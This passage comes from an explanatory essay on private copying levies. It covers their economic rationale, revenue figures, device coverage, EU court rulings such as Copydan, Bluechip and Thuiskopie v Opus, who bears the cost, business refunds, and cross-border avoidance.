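Some defenders of the levy do not rely on harm. One of their arguments is that finding a rightsholder, agreeing a price and enforcing the deal would involve more trouble and expense than most licences for home copying are worth. Poort replies that these transaction costs are a reason to permit the copying, but not necessarily to pay for it.

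Another argument is that the levy pays for a statutory licence, a permission that the law grants to everyone in place of the rightsholder. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal took this view in 2004, when one of its judges described the levy as compensation for rightsholders' "loss of exclusivity". Germany's justice minister, Brigitte Zypries, argued similarly that year that authors should have protection where it is possible and payment where it is not. This argument fits the levy's origins better than the harm test does. But Kretschmer thinks that a compulsory licence needs a policy reason and should make clear to consumers what they may do in return for their money. Zypries herself denied that German law gave anyone a right to make private copies.

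Authors' societies have also argued that copying makes devices more valuable. Filling a 32 GB MP3 player with purchased songs would have cost several thousand euros, by Poort's estimate, so few people would have bought one without the freedom to copy. A study that GESAC commissioned from the consultancy EconLaw concluded that, without a levy, consumers and electronics companies would keep all of this extra value. In a study for the device maker HP, José Luis Ferreira responded by comparing music to screwdrivers. Do-it-yourself books make screwdrivers more useful, but publishers owe the manufacturers nothing, because the manufacturers already benefit from selling more screwdrivers. Music and players likewise make each other more valuable, so it isn't obvious why payments should go only from player makers to music rightsholders.

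Whether private copying is an externality that calls for a corrective tax depends on a prior legal choice, which economic analysis can't settle. At a 2010 seminar that Kretschmer reports, Poort set out two starting points. If authors have a fully enforceable right to control copying, people who copy without paying impose a cost on them, and a charge on copying could correct it. If there is no copyright, the same copying is a benefit that creative work brings to the public. There may then be a case for subsidising authors, but there is none for taxing the copies.

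The case for a subsidy is that songs and films resemble public goods. One person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and people who do not pay are hard to exclude, so a market may produce too little. On this view the levy is a tax that supports culture, and nobody has to measure harm to set it. Like other taxes, it has drawbacks. It makes devices more expensive and may discourage new ones, although the American scholar Neil Netanel argued that it might reduce demand less than a general tax such as VAT. It is also unclear why people who buy phones should support culture when everyone benefits from it. Norway spreads the cost more widely by paying about €4 million a year from the state budget.

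## How much has the levy raised as copying technology changed?

Collecting societies in the EU raised €172.6 million from levies in 2001 and €567.8 million in 2004, according to figures Kretschmer assembled from the European Commission, Stichting de Thuiskopie and a software trade group. Revenue then stayed around €550 million for four years before falling by a fifth in 2009. France, Germany, Italy and Spain accounted for three quarters of the money, so the EU total mostly reflects what happened there.

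Later totals come from CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, whose members receive part of the money. Its *Private Copying Global Study* (2020) put worldwide collections for 2018 at €1.046 billion, of which Europe raised 97%. Its *New Private Copying Global Study highlights the continued importance of private copying* (2026) put the 2024 total at €1.06 billion.

| Year | Area | Collected (€ million) |
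|---|---|---|
| 2001 | EU | 172.6 |
| 2002 | EU | 291.3 |
| 2003 | EU | 376.5 |
| 2004 | EU | 567.8 |
| 2005–2008 | EU | 526.3 to 562.2 a year |
| 2009 | EU | 414.9 |
| 2018 | World | 1,046 |
| 2024 | World | 1,060 |

Revenue probably did not double after 2009, although the table seems to show that it did. The last two rows cover the whole world, and CISAC and Kretschmer drew on different records. CISAC's *Private Copying Global Study 2026* (2026) also summarises a series that follows 32 countries over a longer period. In that series, revenue in 2023 and 2024 was about the same as in 2007–2010 after adjusting for inflation. It has hardly changed in current euros since 2017, so its real value has fallen.

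By CISAC's count, the number of countries with a working levy system rose from 38 in 2017 to 51 in 2026. Nine of the 13 additions are in Africa, but the whole continent collected only €21.1 million in 2018, so the newcomers add little to the total.

The 32-country series has one peak, in 2016, which CISAC attributes to settlements. Manufacturers who dispute a levy may withhold the money, and when they lose or settle, several years' payments can arrive at once. In Germany, manufacturers withheld about €20 million after negotiated rates replaced statutory ones in 2008. In 2010, collecting societies in nine countries claimed about €192 million in mobile phone levies that the industry contested, nearly half of what the whole EU had collected the year before. A single year's total therefore depends partly on when lawsuits end, and it leaves out whatever importers never declared.

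### Bigger memories, vanishing products

French rightsholders now depend heavily on the levy on smartphones. Copie France collects about €250 million a year, down from a peak of nearly €300 million about ten years ago, according to the Commission copie privée's *Compte rendu de la séance du 11 décembre 2025* (2025). Smartphones bring in about 75% of this, which at €14 a phone corresponds to at least 13 million phones a year. Tablets bring in another 10 to 12%, and almost all of the rest comes from external hard drives and television recordings that viewers store online. The French price list covers about twenty kinds of product, but most of them, including the audio cassette, have disappeared from the market.

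Where the levy depends on storage capacity, revenue rises as new devices move into higher bands, without a vote to raise rates. Copie France's schedule for phones still begins with bands for up to 135 megabytes of memory, at €0.50, and up to 537 megabytes, at €1.50. Nearly every new phone is now in the top band, so further growth in storage no longer raises revenue unless the commission adopts new rates.

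A fixed rate per unit of storage could not have lasted. France charges a levy of 1.5 cents on a standard 1.44 MB floppy disk, or a little over €10 per gigabyte. At that rate, the levy on a 256 GB phone would be about €2,700. The actual levy is €14, less than six cents per gigabyte. Storage became so cheap that a gigabyte stopped being a sensible measure of copying, and a charge on computation could have a similar problem if the amount needed for a given AI result keeps falling.

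Revenue shrinks whenever a levied product goes out of use, and its replacement usually carries no levy until a parliament, a commission or a court decides that it should. Kretschmer says revenue began to fall after 2008 because blank tapes, CDs and DVDs were disappearing and manufacturers were contesting the levies on newer products. He credits the earlier rise to the 2001 directive, which is plausible, although the rise also coincided with levies on new media such as the blank DVD.

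Japan has hardly replaced its old products at all. It has a working system, but CISAC reports that the list of charged devices has fallen behind the technology and that revenue is declining sharply. CISAC estimates that levies on phones, tablets and computers could raise up to €212.7 million a year there. (The estimate multiplies device sales by a benchmark levy, so it measures what a levy could collect and not what copying costs anyone.)

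The Dutch government planned to let the levy end as blank CDs fell out of use. In April 2011 the state secretary Fred Teeven announced that no levy on newer devices would replace it, but Dutch phones now carry one.

### Which machines count?

Computers can copy music, but people buy them for many other reasons. In 2009, only four EU countries had a levy on personal computers, compared with 18 that had one on MP3 players and 22 that had one on blank media. Austria was no longer among the four because its Supreme Court had cancelled the computer levy that February, ruling that compensation could be due only on equipment designed for copying.

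American law applies much the same test, and as a result its levy raises almost nothing. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 covers digital audio recorders designed or marketed mainly for making private copies of music. The maker or importer pays 2% of the price it charges for a recorder and 3% for blank digital tapes and discs. The Act does not cover general-purpose computers, and in 1999 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that it did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, either. The Rio copied songs from a computer's hard drive, and the court reasoned that a drive full of programs and other files was not a music recording under the Act. Computers and MP3 players, which people would soon use for most of their music copying, were therefore exempt.

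Canada's levy is similarly narrow, covering only blank audio media. CISAC cites a 2004 appeal ruling as an obstacle to extending it to devices with built-in storage. Canada and the United States together collected €1.0 million in 2018. France, with a fraction of their population, collects about 250 times as much.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that a country may impose a levy on a memory card even if copying is only a secondary function, as long as the owner can use it for copying. But the importance of copying among the card's functions should influence the amount. The case, *Copydan*, concerned cards that Nokia sold with its phones in Denmark. Denmark charged the levy on removable cards but not on the phones' internal memory, and the court added that a country needs a good reason to treat comparable products differently.

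*Copydan* made a levy on phones much easier to defend. It also shifted the argument from whether a levy is due on a device to how high the levy should be, which is harder to settle. A judge can see that a phone stores music, but needs the kind of survey described earlier to know how much its owner copies.

Nearly every computer also meets the test of being merely capable of copying. French rightsholders included computers in their November 2026 proposal, which would add about 40% to current French levy revenue. Musset (2026) reported in *Vos prochains smartphones, tablettes et ordinateurs devraient coûter bien plus cher* that the proposal had angered manufacturers and consumer representatives.

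One practical problem is that many computers are bought for professional use, which Copie France puts at 40 to 50% of the market. If every business had to pay the levy and then claim a refund, Copie France might have to repay it on nearly half of all machines. Copie France and the manufacturers are therefore negotiating an upfront exemption for businesses.

Poland's levy has covered phones and computers since 13 November 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Smartfony i laptopy z nową opłatą. Ciebie też to dotyczy* (2026). Interia Biznes' *Opłata reprograficzna z nową listą nośników. Smartfony i laptopy podrożeją?* reports that the culture ministry put smartphones, laptops and desktop computers on the list of devices subject to the levy. CISAC had estimated that levies on Polish phones, computers and tablets could raise about €40 million a year.

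A phone can incur the levy twice where refurbishing counts as manufacture, because the refurbisher owes the levy even if it was charged when the phone was new. This caused open conflict in France in 2020 and 2021. Parliament confirmed the charge and ordered a study of its economic effects, particularly on refurbishers, but nobody had started the study by December 2025. The consumer group UFC-Que Choisir wants a lower levy on refurbished phones. It told the Commission copie privée that buyers of new products already pay the levy and that reuse saves raw materials.

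The argument for charging the levy again is that the French rate covers only two years of copying, so the first payment does not include a second owner's copies. This reasoning is consistent, but it also applies when someone sells a phone to a neighbour, and nobody pays a second levy on that sale because no manufacturer or importer takes part.

### Whose copy is it?

People now store many of their files in the cloud. The Austrian collecting society Austro-Mechana claimed a levy from Strato, which sells online storage, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. In March 2022 the court held that the private copying exception covers copies people store in the cloud for private use, even on servers they do not own (Wery, 2022, *Le cloud bénéficie de l'exception pour copie privée*).

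The ruling did not require countries to charge cloud companies, provided rightsholders receive fair compensation in some other way. The Netherlands adds a surcharge to phones, tablets and computers, according to CISAC. The surcharge is easy to collect, but people who store nothing online also pay it, and the levy still depends on device sales even though the copies have moved elsewhere.

Downloads from streaming services led to the opposite result. Spotify and Netflix subscribers can save playlists and films to play offline. The service stores these as encrypted files on the subscriber's device. The subscriber can open them only in the service's app and cannot move them, and the service may delete them when the subscription ends. The Dutch levy bodies wanted compensation for these files from computer makers including HP and Dell.

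The Dutch courts disagreed about it. Golunova (2026), in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*, recounts that the District Court of The Hague sided with the levy bodies and the Court of Appeal with the manufacturers. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands then asked the EU's Court of Justice for its interpretation, and the answer came on 16 April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Streaming Without Copying*, a commentary on the judgment, sets out the reasoning:

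1. The private copying exception applies only to the right to reproduce a work. A service that offers offline files to anyone who subscribes is making works available to the public, which is a separate right.
2. Even if a national court did regard the file as a reproduction, a private copy must come from a person who has lawful access to the source and control over the copy. Here the service holds the source, makes the file and controls what happens to it.
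3. Fair compensation makes up for harm that rightsholders suffer because they cannot authorise or prevent private copying. If they keep control through technical locks and license the file, they do not suffer that harm.

The two rulings differ because of who controls the copying. Someone who uploads their own music to online storage decides what to copy and can copy it again, while a streaming subscriber who saves a film offline can do only what the app allows. Both copies depend on a company's computers. Who owns the hardware doesn't decide either case, though it was a reliable guide when people copied onto cassettes.

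The effect on French revenue should be small at first, because French rightsholders had left offline files out of their calculations for legal certainty. Rees (2025) reported in *Spotify, Netflix… Quand le gouvernement tente de taxer la consommation hors connexion* that the government had intervened in the case to argue for charging such files. In the Netherlands, the case went back to the Supreme Court, and Courthouse News reported that the two levy bodies were still studying the judgment and would not comment on its consequences.

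The judgment could matter more for television. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary, recordings on a set-top box are often encrypted too, and viewers may be unable to export them or keep them after cancelling a subscription. Several countries charge a levy on these boxes, and those levies may be unlawful if the court's reasoning applies to them. The French charge on television recordings stored online might be open to the same objection.

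For offline streaming, the judgment in effect accepts Hugenholtz, Guibault and van Geffen's 2003 argument that locks and licences weaken the case for levies. It excludes from levies a kind of copying that grows with streaming, but it does not end levies generally, because people still make copies that no service controls.

### Do people still copy?

DIGITALEUROPE's *The 60-year Copyright Levies saga* (2024) describes private copying as "drastically declining" and calls for an alternative to levies on devices. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Apple, Samsung and Amazon, also opposes levies on cloud services, refurbished products and offline downloads.

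GESAC, which represents authors' societies, called the paper inaccurate and outdated, according to CMU's *Tech sector wants EU to reform private copy levies* (2024). It said that the levy had already adapted to modern habits, that the EU courts had clarified the law, and that the real problem was manufacturers' unwillingness to comply. IMPALA, which represents independent record labels, said that manufacturers profit from the market for copies and keep trying to make someone else pay. Both groups may be right about the manufacturers' motives, but their replies are not evidence that people copy as much as before.

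The minutes of France's Commission copie privée contain better evidence. In March 2026, its adviser Pierre-Jean Benghozi told the commission that people made 38% fewer copies per smartphone than in 2017. He also found that downloading through file-sharing networks had almost vanished and accounted for only 5% of music copies. He thought streaming was replacing lawful copying. Total copying may have fallen less than these figures suggest, or even grown, because by his count there were five times as many mobiles as in 2011. But the two comparisons start from different years and his model covered only music, so multiplying them would not give a reliable total.

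Rightsholders do not really dispute that music copying has declined. Guez, a representative of Copie France, told the Commission copie privée in February that people with streaming subscriptions no longer copied, and that the usage surveys showed music copying falling as streaming spread. But he said many people without subscriptions still copied, including young people with refurbished phones. His colleague El Sayegh put the reach of streaming at 15% and argued that much of the population was unwilling to pay for a subscription.

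These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 15% of people stopped copying and everyone else carried on as before, copies per phone would fall by about 15%, not 38%. The heaviest copiers may have been the first to subscribe, or people without subscriptions may also be copying less, perhaps because they use free streaming services, which an industry representative mentioned at the same meeting.

DigitalEurope is therefore probably right that people copy much less music on each phone. But the quantities behind the French rightsholders' proposal imply that the owner of an average new phone still copies about five songs a month, as well as films, images and books.

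CISAC points out that revenue has been broadly stable for nearly two decades and maintains that levies remain valid. But stable revenue is weak evidence about copying, because it equals the number of devices sold multiplied by the rate. If everyone in France stopped copying tomorrow, Copie France would still collect €14 on nearly every new phone until the commission changed the rate. Conversely, Americans kept copying music onto computers and MP3 players for years while their levy raised hardly anything, because it did not cover those machines.

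DigitalEurope suggests four possible replacements: a fund in the state budget, a direct payment for each copy, a contribution from each household, or a fee on cultural works when people buy them. Finland already has a state fund, which costs little to run and does not rely on phone sales. But its size depends on the government, which in 2024 halved the annual amount from €11 million to €5.5 million. Helen Smith, who heads IMPALA, objects that such a fund makes all taxpayers pay instead of the people who copy.

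After *Padawan*, Spain's government abolished the levy on devices and paid rightsholders from a state fund, in an amount it set each year. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that this arrangement broke the directive because Spain could not ensure that people who made private copies bore the cost. Spain's Supreme Court then annulled the scheme, and a royal decree of July 2017 restored the levy on devices.

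## Who bears the cost, including people who copy nothing?

Like Spain's state fund, a levy on devices does not guarantee that the people who copy bear the cost. The importer pays the levy first, and how much of it buyers bear depends on how much prices rise.

Economists use "incidence" to mean who ends up poorer because of a charge, regardless of who pays it first. Suppose a phone sells for €300 and its importer has to start paying a €14 levy. If the shop price rises to €314, buyers bear the whole cost. If the price stays at €300, the manufacturer, importer and shop bear it between them, and at €307 buyers and sellers each bear half. The split depends mainly on who can more easily do without the sale. Sellers can't raise the price much if buyers are willing to choose another product, but buyers who insist on one particular phone will probably pay more for it.

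Courts have usually assumed that buyers pay the levy. The German Constitutional Court relied on this assumption in 1971. Wolters Kluwer's *Exemptions and compensation schemes for commercial users* explains that the Court of Justice lets countries charge sellers because the sellers can recover the money from private users.

### Prices in 20 countries

Kretschmer tested this assumption by comparing the prices of printers, Apple's iPod Touch and tablet computers in 20 countries, some with levies and some without. For each product he looked up the lowest online price in April 2011, including VAT, and converted it to euros. HP and Apple confirmed the levy rates on their products.

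Kretschmer calculated how closely the price of a device followed the total indirect tax on it, meaning the levy plus VAT. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they show no such pattern. The correlation was 0.29 for an HP Officejet 4500 printer and 0.84 for the 64 GB iPod Touch. Kretschmer concluded that Apple could pass the tax on to its customers, while printer makers faced too much competition to do so and appeared to absorb the levy. The Officejet cost €68 both in Germany, where the levy was €12, and in Britain, where there was no levy.

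These correlations can't show who paid the levy, because most of the tax was VAT. Even in Sweden, which had the highest levy on the iPod Touch at €19.40, VAT came to almost €88. VAT is a percentage of the price, so it rises with the price. Suppose Apple charges €250 before tax in one country and €300 in another, and both have 20% VAT and no levy. The tax is €50 in the first country and €60 in the second, so the shop prices are €300 and €360. Price and tax rise together, although the tax rate is the same in both countries and explains none of the difference in what Apple charges.

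The correlation between the levy alone and price, calculated from Kretschmer's figures, is about −0.2 for the Officejet and 0.5 for the iPod. Without Sweden, which had both the highest iPod levy and the highest price, the iPod correlation falls to about 0.2. Swedes may have been willing to pay more, as Kretschmer thought Scandinavians generally were. Norway had no iPod levy but the second-highest price of the 20 countries.

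Prices for a second HP printer, the Color LaserJet M1132, cast doubt on whether HP always absorbed the levy. The table gives online prices for both printers.

| Country | Officejet price | Officejet levy | LaserJet price | LaserJet levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €68 | €12.00 | €174 | €40.00 |
| Austria | €68 | €3.67 | €173 | €36.85 |
| Spain | €69 | €7.95 | €166 | €10.00 |
| Belgium | €89 | €4.70 | €131 | €56.54 |
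| Netherlands | €70 | none | €141 | none |
| Britain | €68 | none | €144 | none |
| Italy | €68 | none | €119 | none |

The LaserJet cost about €140 on average in the eight sampled EU countries that had no levy on it. Germans and Austrians paid about €34 more, which is close to the levies there and suggests that buyers bore most of the cost. Belgium was an exception, with the highest levy but a below-average price. After VAT and the levy, a Belgian online seller would have kept about €62, compared with €118 in the Netherlands, and that seems too little to make selling worthwhile. Belgium was the only country that required sellers to add the levy explicitly to the retail price, so the online price may have left it out. The same printer cost €180 in a Belgian shop, €49 more than online.

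Kretschmer's explanation for the Officejet is also questionable. If every printer maker owes the levy and strong competition leaves them little profit on each machine, they cannot absorb the levy for long and should raise prices to cover it. HP may have kept the Officejet cheap for another reason, such as the ink it hoped to sell afterwards.

He also thought that many devices sold for roughly the same price across Europe, whatever the local levy. If so, people in countries without a levy may bear part of the cost. A manufacturer that wants a single European price for a phone could recover the French levy by charging slightly more everywhere, including in Ireland.

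There was no sign that levies delayed the launch of tablets. The first iPad went on sale in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Britain on the same day in May 2010, although Germany might have treated it as a computer and charged a levy of €12.15. A tablet manufacturer supported Kretschmer's interpretation that companies ignore the levy at launch and decide later whether to pass it on.

Kretschmer warned that it is hard to establish how much of a levy reaches the buyer. Comparing prices across countries at a single moment cannot separate the effect of the levy from differences in income, competition and taste. A better test would track the price of one device before and after a levy changes, and compare it with the price in a neighbouring country where the levy stayed the same. Poland's extension of its levy to phones and computers in November 2026 makes such a test possible. Until then, the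 best guess is that buyers bear most of a levy that all sellers owe, but the evidence is limited.

### Paying for other people's copies

Even if buyers bear the whole levy, much of it may fall on people who copy nothing. Suppose ten people each buy a phone with a €14 levy, so rightsholders receive €140. Two make 80% of the copies, three make the rest, and five make none. If each person paid in proportion to their copying, the two heavy copiers would owe €56 each, the three light ones about €9 each, and the other five nothing. Under the levy, those five together pay €70, half of the total.

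Under French law, the levy is due once a device reaches private individuals, whether or not they copy anything, according to a report by French finance and culture inspectors, *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée* (Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues, 2022). France refunds professional buyers and exporters, but a private person who only streams music cannot claim a refund.

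It is less clear whether the poor subsidise the rich or the other way round. A flat levy that makes up 7% of the price of a €200 phone makes up only 1.4% of the price of a €1,000 phone. But Guez of Copie France told the Commission copie privée that people with more money prefer streaming subscriptions and therefore copy less. If he is right, better-off subscribers are paying for the copies of people who can't afford a subscription. Varin, who represents refurbishers, replied that the survey under discussion did not show that people on modest incomes copied more.

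Any levy based on average use also charges people who copy nothing, and its defenders can reasonably say that the alternative is monitoring what people do at home. But averaging is easier to accept when most people are near the average. The German committee of 1965 expected that almost every tape recorder would be used to copy some music. If half of all phone owners now copy nothing, cutting the levy from €14 to €7 might correct the total, but people who don't copy would still pay half of that total.

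### Devices bought for work

Businesses have a stronger case for not paying. The private copying exception covers only natural persons, so a company cannot benefit from it.

A Spanish court ordered Padawan to pay €16,759 in private copying levies on discs and players it sold between 2002 and 2004, according to Ventas de Seguridad, a trade publication. Padawan objected that the levy ignored whether its customers were private or professional. In 2010 the Court of Justice agreed with Padawan about devices clearly reserved for business, and the French parliament changed its law to comply in December 2011.

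However, an importer often cannot tell who will use a disc. In *Amazon* (C-521/11, 2013), the court considered an Austrian rule that charged whoever first sold blank media in the country and offered refunds afterwards. The court allowed such rules if practical difficulties justify them and the right to a refund is effective and not excessively difficult to use.

Italy's system failed that test in *Microsoft Mobile Sales* (C-110/15) in 2016. Companies had to negotiate exemptions with the collecting society SIAE, and the court objected that Italian law set no objective criteria for them, so SIAE could treat similar companies differently. It also objected that only the final user could ask for a refund, so a manufacturer or importer that had paid the levy on devices for professional use could not reclaim it.

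These rulings left open whether selling to a business was enough to avoid the levy. The German computer maker and importer bluechip argued that it was. ZPÜ, which collects the levy for several German collecting societies, claimed payment for every computer bluechip sold from 2014 to 2017.

The higher regional court in Munich (OLG München) sided with ZPÜ against the PC seller bluechip in *Pflicht zur Zahlung der Privatkopievergütung bei Lieferung an einen gewerblichen Endabnehmer* (2023). It set the levy at €13.1875 for an ordinary consumer PC and €4 for a business PC, and treated every PC as a consumer PC unless bluechip could prove that a business or public authority had bought it. If bluechip had sold 1,000 ordinary PCs to a city council, it would owe €4,000 with proof of the sale and €13,187.50 without it. It would owe nothing only if it could show that the PCs were clearly reserved for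 uses other than private copying and that people made at most a few private copies on them.

The appeal reached the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Bluechip* (C-822/24) on 15 January 2026. According to the Commission copie privée's summary of the judgment, EU law allows a country to charge manufacturers and importers even when the final buyer is a business, but only on two conditions:

1. Practical difficulties must justify the system, such as the difficulty of finding out who will use the devices and for what.
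2. Manufacturers and importers must be able to avoid the charge by proving that the devices will clearly serve other purposes. If the proof becomes available only after they have paid, they must be able to get their money back.

The court thought that business buyers present such difficulties too. A self-employed person may use the same laptop for invoices and for music. A company can use a computer only through its employees, and the court applies its usual presumption of copying to them too. A company may also sell a computer that still works to a private person. The deciding factor is therefore how people use the device, which the buyer's status alone does not determine.

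A seller can meet the burden of proof with a written statement from the business buyer that nobody will use the devices for private copying. The country must have a body that can check such statements. The court let the German courts decide whether their system meets these conditions.

The collecting society ZPÜ welcomed the ruling, according to Out-Law's *CJEU ruling gives clarity over artists’ compensation for home copying*, and so did Copie France. Kühn (2026), in *Refund of Copyright Levies*, called it good news for businesses because it confirmed that they need not pay where private copying is unlikely. The ruling supports both views in principle, but it helps collecting societies more in practice. A business that does nothing pays the levy, and the seller, who probably never sees the computer again, has to collect the evidence that private copying is unlikely. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at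 Pinsent Masons, advised companies to make collecting this evidence part of their sales process.

The court's presumption is also rather generous to rightsholders. Some employees surely copy music onto office laptops, but that means only that the harm is above zero. Germany is more careful and sets its business rate at about 30% of the consumer rate. This still spreads the cost of a few employees' copies over all firms that buy computers without claiming an exemption.

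### Exempt first or refund later

Whether business buyers are exempted or refunded determines who loses when nobody fills in the forms. Suppose a French firm buys ten new phones for its staff. With an exemption at source, the importer never pays the levy on them. With a refund, Copie France receives €140, and someone has to apply to get it back. The applicant must declare that the phones are for professional use and attach proof that staff know about the restriction, such as internal rules or a poster. Many small firms would probably give up the €140 to avoid the paperwork.

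French figures suggest that most firms bear the cost of the levy even when they do not owe it. In 2021, exemptions and refunds covered about 231,000 of the 3.1 million phones sold to businesses, or 7%, and about 11% of the tablets. Alaoui and colleagues estimated that businesses were paying about €45 million a year on phones and tablets that they did not owe, equal to 15% of France's levy revenue in 2021. Kühn reports that in 2024 companies claimed only €5 million of an estimated €50–70 million in refunds available to them. He names no source, and his firm sells help with refunds, but the implied share of 7 to 10% is close to the 2021 shares.

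The €45 million is probably an upper limit, because the inspectors assumed that no device sold to a business should carry the levy, and *Bluechip* has since rejected that assumption. Still, the court has required refunds to be effective since 2013, and it is hard to call a refund effective when it reaches so few buyers.

The inspectors recommended a simpler refund form, and as a more ambitious reform they proposed exempting all professional purchases at source. They described two ways to do this:

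- **Register the sellers.** In Sweden and Belgium, wholesalers that register can trade without the levy. Only the last seller charges it, because that seller knows whether the customer is a business.
- **Estimate the business share.** Germany uses data from the market research firm IDC to work out what proportion of each company's sales goes to professional customers.

Exemptions have the opposite problem from refunds, because rightsholders receive nothing for private copies that employees make on exempt devices. Sellers also have a reason to report private customers as businesses, so Copie France would need to check sales data more thoroughly. The inspectors also wanted to keep refunds for very small firms, which often buy equipment in ordinary shops, where nobody asks whether a phone is for work.

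The choice will matter more if France starts charging a levy on computers. Professional buyers accounted for 69% of new desktop sales and 53% of new laptop sales in France in 2021, according to IDC data, a higher share than Copie France estimated. If refunds for computers worked as badly as refunds for phones, firms that cannot benefit from the exception might pay about half of the new levy. The exemption that Copie France is negotiating with manufacturers would be a private contract, so the commission would not have to vote on it. Morabito, who represents device makers, asked what *Bluechip* means for countries that exempt any buyer with a VAT number. Such rules are easy to apply, but they rely on the buyer's status, and the court said that status does not establish how people use a device.

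### Paying from the state budget

A state fund avoids these disputes about exemptions and refunds, because importers don't pay and nobody has to sort buyers into groups. Taxpayers bear the cost, whether or not they own a phone. Norway's €4 million a year comes to less than a euro per inhabitant, while the French levy raises between €3 and €4 per inhabitant. But the two countries compensate rightsholders at very different levels, so this doesn't show that a fund costs less for the same compensation.

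In the EU, the main obstacle to state funding is *EGEDA* (C-470/14), the 2016 case that Spanish collecting societies won against Spain's state-funded compensation scheme. The Court of Justice objected that Spain paid the compensation from the general budget, to which companies contribute through their taxes, although the private copying exception does not cover companies and Spain gave them no exemption or refund. The Court did not forbid state funding in principle. As Alaoui and colleagues summarise the rule, only natural persons who may actually have made copies should bear the cost.

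The levy meets this standard less well in practice than in law. French companies also paid for private copying in 2021, through the levy on their phones and tablets. The legal difference is that they could have claimed refunds, but nobody did so for more than nine in ten of the phones. If a manufacturer absorbs part of the levy, its shareholders bear a cost that the court wants copiers to bear, and no court checks shop prices for this. A private person who never copies pays under both systems, and the court's presumption about devices makes this lawful under a levy.

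*EGEDA* seems to allow a fund that only individuals pay into, for example through a supplement to income tax, since the court's objection concerned companies. Finland has kept its fund, although it too is financed from the state budget. Norway is outside the EU, so the Court of Justice has no jurisdiction over its scheme.

Collecting societies' strongest objection to paying compensation from the state budget is that a government needing to save money can cut the fund, as Finland's did by half in 2024. A cut would be justified if private copying had fallen by as much, but a government does not have to base its annual budget on the amount of copying. The French inspectors also advised against moving the levy into the state budget.

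Levies can also be cut. Germany's collections fell 28%, from €307 million in 2020 to €221 million in 2021, after a renegotiation of the rates. That was a smaller fall than Finland's 50%, and rightsholders took part in the renegotiation, whereas a government can cut a fund without their agreement. A law could limit a government's freedom to do this by tying the fund to a regular estimate of the harm, but the estimate would have to come from the same kind of survey that France uses to set its levy.

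## How have sellers and buyers avoided the levy?

Rightsholders lose money when a government or commission publicly cuts their compensation, and also when the rate stays the same but the levy goes unpaid. Some buyers avoid the levy lawfully by shopping in a country where it is lower. Some importers and sellers evade it by not declaring their goods. Large manufacturers have more often openly refused to pay, keeping the money while they dispute the levy in court.

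Whether buyers can lawfully avoid the levy by shopping abroad depends on who owes it. Austrian law charges only businesses that put recording media on the Austrian market, so someone from Salzburg who buys discs in a Bavarian shop and takes them home owes nothing. In France, people who order blank media from another EU country owe the French levy themselves, according to *Private copying and e-commerce* (2013), a note by the French law firm Soulier Avocats. Most buyers did not know they owed it. The firm put the maximum penalty at three years in prison and a fine of €300,000 per disc, or €30 million for a pack of 100.

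### A pack of discs on each side of the border

The levy on blank discs tempted people to shop abroad because it could exceed the price of the disc itself. In an example from Soulier Avocats, 100 blank CDs cost €15 on a foreign website and €60 in France. The French levy in 2007 was €0.35 per CD before VAT (Pottier, 2007, *La « taxe Sacem » doit être clairement indiquée*), or about €42 for the pack with VAT. Soulier Avocats puts the French rate at 12 times the German one, so the German levy on the same pack would be about €3.50 with VAT.

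| Seller | Price without levy | Levy | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| French shop that pays the French levy | €18 | €42 | €60 |
| German shop that pays the German levy | €15 | €3.50 | €18.50 |
| Foreign shop that pays no levy | €15 | none | €15 |

The amounts are approximate, because they combine rates from 2007 and 2013 and assume that the €15 price included no levy. Even so, a French customer could save about €41.50 at a German shop that paid the German levy in full. A shop that paid no levy could undercut that German shop by only €3.50. Stricter collection of the German levy would therefore have barely helped French shops. A charge on AI chips could have the same weakness if customers can rent computing from a data centre abroad.

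Phones are different because the levy is a small part of the price. The levy on a 128 GB phone was €3.25 in Spain and €15.50 in Portugal in 2024, according to DIGITALEUROPE. A Portuguese customer who shops in Spain saves about €12 at most, which is hardly enough to justify a trip. But a dealer who brings 1,000 of these phones into Portugal without declaring them avoids €15,500 in Portuguese levies.

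### The German shop that sold to the Dutch

From the end of 2003, the German company Opus sold blank media to Dutch customers through Dutch-language websites. Under Dutch law, the importer owed the levy, so Opus's terms of sale made the customer the importer by having carriers deliver the goods in the customer's name. In practice, Opus hired the carriers. Customers could pay into a Dutch bank account and return goods to a Dutch address.

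Nobody paid a levy on these sales in either country. Opus's prices were generally lower than the Dutch levy alone, so a Dutch shop that paid the levy could not have matched them even with free discs.

Stichting de Thuiskopie, the Dutch collecting society, went to court in 2005 and lost twice, because the judges accepted that the customers were the importers. The Dutch Supreme Court saw that if only the customers were liable, nobody would pay, because a collecting society cannot realistically trace every household that orders discs. It asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether EU law allowed that result.

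In the CJEU's *Thuiskopie v Opus* (2011), the judges reasoned as follows:

1. A country that allows private copying must make sure that rightsholders actually receive compensation for harm on its territory.
2. The harm occurs where the buyers live, because they make the copies.
3. If the country cannot collect from the buyers, its courts must look for a reading of national law that makes the commercial seller pay.
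4. It makes no difference that the seller is based in another member state.

The court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, had proposed that a foreign seller should pay only if it targets customers in the country, for example by using their language or a local domain name. Otherwise a shop that had sold one or two discs to the Netherlands might owe less than it would cost to collect. The judgment does not include this limit, although Opus would clearly have had to pay even with it.

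Jääskinen also pointed out that national courts need not interpret a law against its wording. A country whose law plainly exempts foreign sellers would therefore have to change it. The ruling is less useful against a seller outside the EU, which may have no office or assets that a European court can reach. DIGITALEUROPE complained in 2024 that direct sales from outside the EU still bypassed the levy.

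### When two countries charge for the same disc

Honest sellers may have to pay twice when the levy is collected in the buyer's country, because their goods may already carry another country's levy. This problem came up when the Austrian collecting society Austro-Mechana sued Amazon over recording media that Amazon had sold to Austrian customers from 2002 to 2004. Austro-Mechana claimed €1,856,275 for the first half of 2004 alone. It did not know how much Amazon had sold during the rest of the period, so it first had to get a court in Vienna to order Amazon to produce its accounts.

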